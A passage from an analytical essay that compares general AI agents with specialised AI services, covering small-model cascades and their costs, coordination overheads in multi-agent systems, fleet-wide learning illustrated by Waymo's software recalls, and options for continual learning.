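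They also concede that one system that both predicted protein structures and folded laundry might match the specialists if it developed specialised parts internally, for instance by sending each request to a different subset of its parameters. Some large models already do this. Their users deal with one general model, so buyers don't always need separate products to get the benefits of specialisation.

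Even the team's recommended alternative needs a broad foundation. They want AI that learns new tasks quickly and think this requires generic knowledge, which a system could learn from unlabelled data. Specialists built on that knowledge would look much like Barnett's adapted foundation models. The paper reports no experiment of its own, so it doesn't measure how much better the specialists would be.

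### Small models inside agents

An agent often uses its language model to produce the same few kinds of output repeatedly, such as commands in a fixed format. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) argued that a large general model is wasted on most of this work, and proposed using small models by default and large ones sparingly. By "small" they meant a model that can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough for one user, which in 2025 usually meant fewer than 10 billion parameters. They estimated that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion.

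A developer would begin by recording the requests that an agent sends to its large model and grouping similar ones. For each group, the developer would fine-tune a small specialist model on roughly 10,000 to 100,000 examples, then send those requests to it instead. If the small model learns by imitating the large model's answers, it benefits from the large model's training without the expense of repeating it, which is another economy of scope.

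The paper's evidence for specialists is mixed. An 8-billion-parameter model from Salesforce did better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools, which supports the case for specialists. Some other comparisons are with older large models. SmolLM2, for example, matched 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier, which shows that small models improve quickly but not that they beat current large ones. Belcak's team works at NVIDIA, which sells chips for running AI and made two of the seven model families that the paper cites as evidence.

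Belcak and colleagues considered the objection that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better, even on a narrow task. They answered that fine-tuning can make a small model reliable enough, and that agents break problems into subtasks so simple that deeper understanding adds little. This assumes the work divides well, which Ngo doubted for tasks such as writing an essay about a theory.

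Belcak's team was less sure about the cost of hosting. A general model serves requests of every kind, so its hardware stays busy, while a specialist's hardware may sit idle between requests. Suppose the specialist's hardware costs a twentieth as much per hour and can handle the same number of requests. If it is busy only 5 percent of the time and the general model's hardware is always busy, the two cost the same per request. The team thought the question was still open but expected small models to cost less.

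### Trying the cheap model first

The potential saving was large at November 2026 prices. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Meta's smallest model, Muse Ember, with Meta's larger Muse Wonder. The company's Intelligence Index combines nine tests of abilities such as programming, office work, physics and factual knowledge. Ember scored 36 and Wonder scored 44, but Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 also scored 36, at $0.41 per task, almost three times Ember's cost.

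The figures for Meta's range come from Artificial Analysis' *Meta*, a page that compares the company's models:

| Model and reasoning effort | Index score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember, maximum | 36 | $0.14 | 4.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, maximum | 37 | $2.39 | 15.1 |
| Muse Wonder, high | 41 | $4.56 | 12.9 |
| Muse Wonder, maximum | 44 | $6.95 | 18.0 |

Ember is a small general model. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) advertises it for "the work agents repeat all day", including coding subtasks, extracting information and routing requests. The difference in price therefore lets companies save money by sorting jobs by difficulty, without training a separate model for each subject.

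Suppose a company tries Ember first on every job and passes on to Wonder the 20 percent that Ember can't do. If using Wonder for one job costs 1, the average cost is

0.02 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.22

or $1.53 per job instead of $6.95. The average time falls from 18 minutes to 7.8, although a job that has to go on to Wonder takes 22.2 minutes altogether. If half the jobs go on, the cost rises to 0.52. Before the cost of checking, the company saves money as long as fewer than 98 percent of jobs go on.

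The share of tasks passed on depends on the type of work. Artificial Analysis found that Ember and Wonder both scored about 68 percent on a test of business-software workflows, so a company with similar work would have little reason to pay for Wonder. Meta reports only 37.8 for Ember on a test with the same name and doesn't explain the difference, so the exact score is uncertain.

Factual questions are harder for Ember, which declined to answer 64 percent of them. If the company passed all of those to the larger model, and the price ratio were the same for such questions, the cost would be 0.66. Declining is useful because it shows which questions need the larger model. But Ember answered only 21 percent of the questions correctly. It neither declined nor correctly answered the remaining 15 percent or so, and the company would need another way to detect those.

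The cost of checking Ember's work can use up the saving. In the 20 percent example, using Ember first saves $5.42 per job, which pays for about 5.4 minutes of review at $60 an hour. Wonder's work may need review too, so only the cost of extra checking should be subtracted from the saving. Automatic checks, such as running a program's tests, cost much less where they exist.

A checker that misses failures makes the arrangement look cheaper than it is. If the checker catches only three-quarters of Ember's failures, 15 percent of jobs go on to Wonder instead of 20, and the cost falls to 0.17. But 5 percent of all jobs then go out with undetected failures, and the computing bill doesn't include the damage those failures cause.

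### Breadth on both sides of the comparison

General models are strong evidence against a world in which developers train a separate system from scratch for every task. They are weaker evidence for AGI agents, because a task-focused service can use the same model, so the benefits of breadth are not unique to AGI agents.

Cheap models don't give services an advantage over AGI agents either. An agent with an open-ended goal could send its routine work to Ember and keep the difficult decisions for Wonder, as the company in the example does.

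Some jobs may require many kinds of knowledge and skill at once. Barnett suggested that a small, cheap model could eventually handle translation, but that an AI chief executive might benefit so much from generality that narrowing the model would be a false economy. The coordinator in Drexler's essay has a similarly broad job. He thought it would need to know what to ask other systems rather than know all the answers, so developers could limit its knowledge by filtering its training data. However, he warned that a coordinator with few abilities of its own could still direct enormous AI resources.

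A general model in that position could also do much of the work itself instead of delegating it, an option a narrow specialist lacks. Delegating to cheaper helpers saves money only if their lower price outweighs the cost of briefing them and combining their results.

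## One agent or many: the cost of coordination

An orchestrator that gives part of a job to a helper has to specify the task, pass on the relevant information and check the result. A single agent that does the whole job avoids much of this work. Companies face a similar choice when they decide whether to do something themselves or pay another firm to do it, and economists have a theory of how they choose.

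### Why firms exist

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist. If markets are good at directing work, people could sell each small task separately instead of taking jobs and following a manager's instructions. Coase answered that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find a seller, agree on a price and write a contract that says what happens if something goes wrong. An employer can simply tell an employee to do something different. But managing people has costs too, so a company grows until organising one more piece of work internally costs as much as buying it from outside.

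Economists call the costs of using a market "transaction costs." AI services have similar overhead, because each handoff between them requires a specification and a check, and may lose some of the context. A firm's employees divide up the work, so a firm resembles an orchestrator with a team of helpers more than it resembles a single agent. A single agent has nobody to brief, but it has to do all the work itself.

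*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) argued that the obstacles that limit the growth of human firms may not apply to AI. People communicate slowly and know more than they can put into words, while AI agents can exchange information almost instantly. Many people would also rather not work, so employers have to monitor them, but developers could in principle design agents that don't shirk. Hadfield and Koh cited a model in which falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms that operate in many industries.

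That prediction is about who owns the agents. One huge company could run thousands of separate services without any single agent that does everything. Cheaper communication would also make it easier to buy services from other companies, so by Coase's reasoning, firms grow only if the cost of organising work internally falls by more than the cost of buying it in.

Specifying the work may remain difficult even if communication takes no time or compute. Hadfield and Koh compared the instructions people give an AI system to a contract, which can never cover every situation. Human colleagues fill the gaps with shared norms and guesses about what the other person meant. An AI service that receives a short brief has to do the same while knowing less about the whole job than the agent that wrote the brief.

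### The arithmetic of a handoff

Suppose six services do a job one after another, which takes five handoffs. Each handoff has a 95 percent chance of preserving everything the next service needs, and the job fails if any of them loses something. The chance that all five succeed is

0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

Now suppose the developer adds a check at each handoff that catches and repairs half the losses. Each handoff then succeeds 97.5 percent of the time, and the chance that the whole job succeeds rises to 0.975^5, or about 0.88. If a finished job is worth $100, the five checks together add $10.70 to its expected value. They are worth having only if each costs less than about $2.15, including the cost of the delay.

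A single check at the end may be a better trade-off. If it catches half of the failed jobs and the services redo those jobs once, about 86 percent of jobs succeed. The developer runs one check instead of five, but has to run 11 percent of the jobs twice.

Economists including Mert Demirer and John Horton have modelled how AI automates chains of adjacent tasks. Suppose an AI system does the first and third steps of a job, a person does the second, and each handoff costs $5. Letting the AI do the second step as well removes two handoffs and saves $10. If its work on that step is worth $3 less than the person's, the employer still gains $7. An agent that can do several adjacent steps may therefore be worth using even for steps that something else does better.

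A single agent can lose information too. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a job's history no longer fits, the software has to cut or summarise it, and a poor summary loses information much as a poor handoff does. The comparison is therefore between what a team loses in its messages and what one agent loses in a long history.

### What division can gain

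The most obvious gain from using several agents is time. If a job has six independent parts that take an hour each, six agents can finish it in an hour plus the time it takes to brief them and combine their results. One agent doing the parts in order would need six hours.

Competition can also improve reliability. Suppose three teams attempt the job separately, each with a 77 percent chance of success, and a perfect checker picks out any correct result. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98.8 percent. If half of each team's failures come from a blind spot they all share, the chance falls to 88.5 percent, and adding more teams with the same blind spot could not raise it above 88.7 percent.

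Copies of one model are especially likely to share blind spots. Hadfield and Koh cited the "Flash Crash" of 2010 as a precedent for the damage that correlated mistakes can do. US shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes, and automated trading probably made the fall worse.

The order in which agents check each other's work matters too. Hadfield and Koh described a model for decisions with two options, where the right one is known but someone may carry it out wrongly. Each agent's score is its chance of correcting an existing error divided by its chance of introducing a new one. Agents with higher scores should go later, so the agent that fixes the most errors shouldn't always go last. Suppose one reviewer fixes 80 percent of errors but spoils 10 percent of correct work, for a score of 8, while a more careful one fixes 60 percent and spoils 5 percent, for a score of 12. If 30 percent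 of the work starts out wrong, 9.6 percent is still wrong when the careful reviewer goes last, compared with 11.6 percent when the careful reviewer goes first.

Reviewers can also talk each other out of the right answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that estimated the probabilities of events. In one case, they criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

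### A controlled comparison

Many comparisons of teams with single agents give them different prompts, tools or amounts of computing. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to keep all three the same. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent: the agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs together without comparing them.
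- Centralised: an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- Decentralised: the agents discuss the problem with one another over several rounds.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator is in charge, but the agents can also exchange some messages directly.

The researchers tested these arrangements with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations. The table gives average success rates for three of the arrangements.

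| Kind of work | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

Financial analysis is well suited to being split among agents. One agent can read the regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent had to do these searches one after another and didn't search widely enough.

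Crafting in Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone on the crafting grid and made the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. Looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

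On average, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents, but results ranged from 81 percent better to 70 percent worse. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45 percent of the tasks. This finding held up better than their others under stricter statistical tests, but it has exceptions. On office tasks, for example, the single agent scored 62.9 percent, and decentralised teams still did better, at 66.4 percent.

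Teams also used many more turns, meaning rounds of reasoning and response. A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. The paper states that every system used the same total of reasoning tokens. It also states that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token as centralised teams, though their success rates were nearly the same. These statements can't both be true if they count the same tokens, so the systems' computing use may have been less closely matched than the paper states.

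In the paper, teams of agents failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The paper also reports that independent teams "amplified" errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, but these figures are estimates based on the extra work that coordination failures caused in the agents' logs, not counts of failed tasks.

More surprisingly, centralised teams that mixed strong and weak models did better with a weak orchestrator and strong helpers than with the reverse, for all three companies' models. The test covered only web research. If the result holds for other work, a company that needs to save money should choose a cheaper coordinator before it chooses cheaper helpers. Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence*, by contrast, predicts that large models will coordinate and smaller ones will supply the specialised knowledge.

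The experiments used models from 2025. Two of the six benchmarks had only 20 tasks per combination, so a single success rate on either is typically uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The broad contrast between financial analysis and crafting is much larger and comes from the bigger benchmarks.

### Equal time to think

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offered a mathematical reason to expect teams to lose. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C everything a single agent knows about it, and M the message that one team member writes from C for the next. A theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

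I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can't reveal more about the answer than the material it came from. Anyone who had C could write the same message and then do whatever its recipient would have done, so the best possible use of C is at least as good as the best possible use of M.

The theorem compares ideal readers, but real models overlook things in long or confusing texts. A team might do better if its messages leave out what would have distracted a single agent. The inequality also assumes that M comes only from C. A helper that opens a different website brings back information the single agent never had, so the theorem barely applies to research teams that search in parallel.

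Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require several linked facts, without any searching. They gave single agents and five kinds of team the same maximum number of "thinking tokens", the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The sequential team, which most resembled a single agent, split each question into steps and passed written results from one step to the next. These are average scores across four models and two sets of questions:

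| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% |

Teams did better at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discounted this budget because it was too small for useful reasoning. At larger budgets, the single agent led on average. Its lead over the sequential team stayed close to 4 points, while its lead over the best kind of team shrank to almost nothing at 10,000 tokens. Handoffs therefore seem to reduce performance, and teams whose agents debate or take different roles can recover most of the loss if they have enough tokens.

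The experiment also confirmed that teams can handle bad material better than a single agent. The sequential team overtook the single agent when the researchers replaced 70 percent of the text with random words, but the single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences instead.

Letting a single agent and a sequential team compete might produce more correct answers than using either alone. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 thinking tokens, both systems correctly answered the same 265 of 1,175 questions. The single agent alone got another 124 right, and the team alone got another 72. Running both and always choosing the right answer when either had it would have raised the score from the single agent's 33 percent to 39 percent. That would use about twice as many thinking tokens and require a judge who can recognise the right answer.

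### How teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven popular systems of cooperating agents in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and found that the systems failed on between 41 and 86.7 percent of their tasks. Six experts helped develop a classification of 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. The researchers later used a language model to apply the classification to 1,642 records of agents at work.

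These failure rates don't measure the cost of coordination, because the main experiments had no single agent doing the same tasks. Some of the failures can also happen with only one agent, such as repeating a finished step, losing track of the conversation and disobeying the task's instructions. Others, such as ignoring what another agent has said, require at least two agents.

Checks on each agent may also miss errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that an unchecked error can spread from agent to agent. A developer therefore has to test the whole system as well as its parts, so dividing the work adds a second round of tests.

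### Research and code

In June 2025 two companies published seemingly opposite advice. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans a search and sends out several helpers at once, each with its own context window. On the company's internal test, this system outperformed a single agent by 90.2 percent. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found them by dividing the work, while the single agent searched too slowly and failed.

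However, Anthropic's teams typically used nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents (about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, compared with about 4 times). Anthropic attributed most of the benefit of using a team to these extra tokens. On a public test of finding obscure information, the number of tokens alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance.

Tran and Kiela's results suggest that a single agent might have closed some of the gap with a larger budget, but it would have to fit much more reading into one context window and would still search slowly. Having the lead agent start three to five helpers in parallel, each using several tools at once, cut research time for complex questions by up to 90 percent. Customers who need an answer the same day may be willing to pay for the extra tokens.

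In early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent research system, poor specification led to wasted work. The lead agent sometimes started 50 helpers for a simple question. When it told helpers only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 crisis in car manufacturing while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The developers had to teach the lead agent to give each helper an objective, an output format, advice on sources and clear limits.

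Yan (2025) gives the opposite advice in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Walden Yan, who works at Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, argues that every action involves decisions nobody has written down. Suppose one agent writes a program's payment page while another writes its order history. If the first stores prices in cents and the second assumes dollars, each page may work on its own, but the two won't work correctly together.

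Yan wanted agents to share their full context. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) compares the alternative to the game of telephone, in which a whispered message changes as it is passed along. But if the main agent has built up 100,000 tokens of history and starts five helpers, they have to read a total of 500,000 tokens before doing any work. Sharing context also doesn't stop helpers that work at the same time from making conflicting decisions, because none of them can see what the others are about to do.

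The two companies disagreed less than their titles suggest. Anthropic acknowledged that most coding has fewer tasks that can be done in parallel than research does, and that teams work poorly when all the agents need the same context. Agents that edit the same program often interfere with each other, which rarely happens when they read different websites.

Yan changed position as the technology improved. In March 2026, Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* announced that one Devin could divide a large task among several others, each on its own virtual machine. A month later, Yan's *Multi-Agents* (2026) reported that some teams of agents now worked in practice. In these teams, several agents contribute ideas or criticism, but only one at a time makes changes. Yan still saw little real use of agents that write code in parallel.

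One of these arrangements gives Devin's code to a separate reviewer. Cognition, which sells the product, reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change and that 58 percent of them are severe, according to ZenML's summary in *Multi-Agent Systems in Production*. These figures support Drexler's case for independent checks, but they don't show how many of those bugs Devin would have found by reviewing its own work for the same price.

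Drexler admits in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that coordination overhead had undercut the value of specialised models. He expects this overhead to fall as AI systems get better at choosing specialists and keeping track of context, and Cognition's change of mind fits that expectation. But a better model can also do more of the job alone. If the 45 percent threshold in Kim and colleagues' experiments still holds, then as single agents improve, there will be more tasks where a team of the same model adds little. Teams then move on to harder tasks, much as in Shah's moving frontier.

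### Ten thousand agents

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

That is 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years for one agent running without a break. Even if a single agent could have avoided 99 percent of that work by never repeating an attempt, it would still have needed about a year.

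The experiments on small teams make this success look unlikely. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, roughly as 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 for n agents. They concluded that, on a fixed budget, agents in teams larger than three or four have too little left for reasoning. If the formula held for 10,000 agents, far more than the experiments tested, they would take about 21 million turns, or more than 2,000 each. But OpenAI could afford an enormous budget, and agents that mostly explore separate approaches don't need to exchange messages nearly that often.

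Dividing work among many agents is also unusually safe in mathematics. A computer can check a finished proof, so thousands of failed attempts cost money but don't spoil the successful one. This is close to the perfect checker in the example of the three competing teams. Few other jobs have such a checker. A company that asked 10,000 agents for a marketing plan, for example, would have no comparable way to recognise the best answer.

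A single success can't show how many of the agents were necessary. The agents' starting point is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and a colleague, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the agents began with a promising method, their search was easier than the problem's fame suggests.

For ordinary software, the useful number of agents is probably far smaller. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building a web application used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. Total use kept rising as the team grew, so eight isn't necessarily the cheapest or best team size. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes comparing designs that differ by one agent to see whether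 the extra agent is worth its cost, which amounts to applying Coase's rule for the size of a firm to agents.

### Copies under an orchestrator

When one Devin manages five others, it isn't obvious whether a customer has bought one agent or six services. Daniel Kokotajlo would stress that the copies share the same weights and whatever values training gave them. Kim and colleagues would call the six Devins a multi-agent system, because they define a single agent as one running copy of a model that does all its observing, planning and acting in one continuous loop.

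Counting loops is a convenient rule for an experiment but a poor one for the dispute about AGI agents, because the count can change when little else does. For example, a developer could give a single agent's job to two copies that take turns and share their full history.

Private information matters more. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies failures that arise only when agents work for different people, keep information from one another or run in separate environments. For example, one agent may never discover that another can do what it needs. If the copies can fail in these ways, they are meaningfully separate, and handoffs between them have real drawbacks. By this standard the managed Devins are separate, because each has its own machine and reports back to a coordinator. People can also inspect each one's work, as they could with any other service.

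Whether a team of agents is a service or an AGI agent depends on both whether it has separate parts and whether its goal has an end and a budget. The single agents that beat teams in these experiments all had fixed weights and worked on bounded tasks. Their advantage counts against splitting a job among many small services, but a single task-focused agent can provide that advantage.

A developer could test whether a team's value depends on its members being copies by replacing some of them with equally capable models from other companies, while keeping the instructions and formats the same. If the team did just as well, its members would be interchangeable services. If it did much worse, its value would depend partly on something the copies share, such as the way they interpret a short brief. Kim and colleagues made a start by testing 13 mixed teams on web research. The mixed teams with an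 orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the strong model, while those without one scored 2 points higher. But many of the replacements were weaker models, which may explain the drop.

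## Learning on the job or upgrading from outside

Copies of a model start with the same knowledge, and their developer can let them share what they learn after that. If one robotaxi drives into a flooded street, the company can change the software and update every car. The classic AGI agent would learn from the flood by itself, changing its weights or methods as it worked. That ability adds value only where it is faster or better than waiting for an upgrade.

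### Learning as a fleet

Drexler saw the idea that an agent learns alone as another assumption carried over from biology. If N systems do similar work and send their records to one developer, together they gather experience N times as fast as one system would, and each bears only 1/N of the cost of training.

Suppose a car meets a loose horse on the road once in 10,000 hours of driving, on average. A car that learns alone has to drive for about 10,000 hours, or 14 months without a break, before it meets its first horse. A fleet of 1,000 cars meets its first horse after about 10 hours. If the developer corrects the software on every car immediately, each car has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being the one that met the horse unprepared. The fleet also needs less human advice, because a person has to explain how to handle a horse once instead of 1,000 times.

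Real corrections take time, and the fleet keeps meeting horses until the new version arrives. If one car meets the hazard every T hours and the fix takes D hours, a fleet of N cars has about 1 + N × D/T unprepared encounters. If each car learned perfectly from its own first encounter, there would be N. Pooled learning therefore does better only when the fix takes less time than a single car typically goes between encounters. With 1,000 cars and a fix that takes 30 days, the numbers are:

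| One car meets the hazard every | Unprepared encounters, each car learning alone | Unprepared encounters, pooled learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 1,000 | 73 |
| 1,000 hours | 1,000 | 721 |
| 100 hours | 1,000 | 7,201 |

Pooling is best for rare events, and learning alone is best for common events that take a long time to fix. But a developer would probably notice the common ones while testing, before release. The comparison also favors the lone learner by assuming it draws the right conclusion from a single horse.

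### How fixes reach Waymo's cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, upgrades its cars from outside and has a strong safety record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. By those figures, its cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths. An independent study of about 50 million miles, which counted crashes differently, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

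These figures show that a system can do dangerous work well without modifying itself, but they include no comparison with a fleet whose cars learn individually. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software, so versions that no longer exist drove many of those miles.

Distribution is the easy part of an upgrade. When Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars were driving past stopped school buses, it owned every affected vehicle, and all of them already had the new version, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Waymo issued two more recalls in November 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned intersections where a police officer directs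 traffic, and Waymo had finished the update for it on November 6, about two weeks before filing the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

The other recall concerned cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no fix for it, and an earlier attempt had not solved the problem. In June it had recalled 3,871 cars for entering freeway construction zones. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026), the software failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began updating the software on June 16, but eleven more closed-lane incidents followed between October 1 and November 9. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. The school-bus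 update may have failed too, since Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

Waymo can therefore change every car quickly, but it can't always tell what to change or whether the change has worked. It isn't clear that learning on the job would have helped with closed lanes. If the cars share the risk equally, eleven incidents in 40 days among 4,488 cars is about one per car every 45 years, so a car that learned only from its own mistakes would wear out long before it had this one to learn from.

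One drawback of pooling, which individual learning avoids, is that a mistake in an update reaches the whole fleet as quickly as a correction does. But if each car learned for itself, a regulator would have 4,488 different driving systems to examine. Because the cars share one version, Waymo could at least take all of them off the freeway for the same reason.

### Workers who never settle in

The case for learning on the job is stronger in an office, where employees often get new kinds of tasks that nobody has trained for. Richard Ngo argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that a system able to pick up new tasks as quickly as people do wouldn't need retraining for each one. In meta-learning, a developer trains a system to have this ability by giving it many different tasks and rewarding it for improving quickly within each, so that it acquires a general way of learning. Ngo thought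 meta-learning was very important and fitted poorly into the services model, in which a separate process builds a new service when a new task arrives.

Large language models partly support Ngo's view. If someone shows a model three invoices in a company's format, it will usually produce a fourth. But its weights don't change during the session, and it keeps nothing afterward. Rapid learning can therefore happen within a bounded job, so it is compatible with a service. Ngo's objection still applies to anything a system has to remember from one job to the next.

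Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, described the economic value of that kind of learning in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel spent over a hundred hours building tools from language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. The models were mediocre at these tasks and didn't get better. After Patel rewrote several paragraphs of an essay, a model would begin to make good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Patel still hired people for the work because they noticed small things and improved month after month.

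An invented example shows why improvement can matter more than a good start. An AI editor does work worth $1,000 a week and never changes. A new employee starts at $800 a week and improves by $10 every week. The employee catches up after 20 weeks and produces $54,860 of work over the first year, compared with the AI's $52,000. But if the developer releases an upgrade after six months that makes the AI worth $1,100 a week, the AI produces $54,600, nearly as much as the employee. An upgrade can make up for most of the missing experience, provided it adds the skills this particular job requires.

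Patel doubted that written instructions could do the same. In Patel's analogy, a student tries to play the saxophone once, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play. No notes, however good, would produce a saxophonist. Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Patel also gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people do by 2032.

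The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that Patel's podcast tasks probably needed only some simple fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning, which companies hadn't yet packaged as an easy product. Greenblatt thought most useful tasks had a different bottleneck, such as models getting confused partway through a job. Coding agents have since improved enormously even though their weights don't change during use, which supports Greenblatt's view. This is weaker evidence about jobs like editing, where success depends on one person's taste.

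Patel's argument also supports the lone agent less than it first appears to. Patel expected copies of a model that could learn on the job to combine their lessons, so that one AI would in effect learn every job in the economy. Drexler's fleet also pools lessons, but with a longer delay. If Patel is right about the value of such a system, most of that value comes from pooling.

### Knowledge that stays in one place

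Drexler limited his argument to systems that perform similar tasks. When a lesson is useful in only one workplace, N is 1 and no other system can share the burden of learning it.

Patel gave an example in a later essay, *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term*. At a dinner, a biologist mentioned having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a standard image-recognition problem and easy to train for. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a custom training process for each laboratory and each small part of the job would cost more than it saved. A new human assistant learns to recognise the cells from a colleague on the job.

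A firm's habits are like the laboratory's slides, because a rule such as "send the finance director one page, never two" may be wrong everywhere else. A client's secrets might be useful to others, but a law firm can't let its AI supplier train a shared model on them. News is easy to share but goes out of date, so a model trained on last quarter's prices may be less accurate than one that looks up current prices.

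None of this knowledge has to go into a system's weights, though. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* predicts that more knowledge will move out of models and into explicit stores that people can update. Drexler also expects people to be able to filter and audit what AI systems learn. A law firm could then keep its secrets in its own store and share only general lessons with the supplier, such as how to format a contract. Separating the two would be hard when the most useful lesson is about a particular client.

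### Four places to keep a lesson

Developers can already choose among several arrangements between a completely fixed system and one that rewrites itself:

| Where the lesson goes | How long it lasts | Self-modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the text the model is reading | Until the session ends | No |
| External memory: files or a database | Until someone deletes or replaces it | Only if the system rewrites its own methods there |
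| Periodic fine-tuning by a separate process | Until the next version | No |
| Continual weight updates during use | Until later updates overwrite it | Yes |

External memory is the difficult case. An agent that records a customer's address has learned a fact but still works the same way, whereas one that writes itself a new procedure and follows it on every later job has changed its methods while in use. By the definition used so far, that is self-modification, though a mild form, because a person can read and delete the procedure.

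Periodic fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but however often it happens, it isn't self-modification as long as a separate process collects the data, trains a new version and tests it before release. One reply to Patel, from an *AI 2027* writer, described a gradual route to continual learning in which a company fine-tunes its model on new data every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from the model's work. If lessons arrive evenly, each waits an average of three and a half days under weekly training and half a day under daily training, plus the time for training and tests. Few office lessons are urgent enough for this delay to justify a system that changes without a test.

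### What memory adds

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures whether experience makes an AI system better at its job, whereas older tests of AI memory mostly measured whether a system could recall something from a past conversation. The benchmark gives systems sequences of related problems in six fields, including sales forecasting, software engineering and poker.

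In one sequence, the system answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure labels. Prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system can look things up to 15 times per question and scores higher if it uses fewer lookups. Halfway through, the database's owner renames the tables and changes some formats, so part of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

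Each system also did every problem with no memory of the others, as a service that resets after each job would. The researchers then calculated:

gain = (average score with memory − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without)

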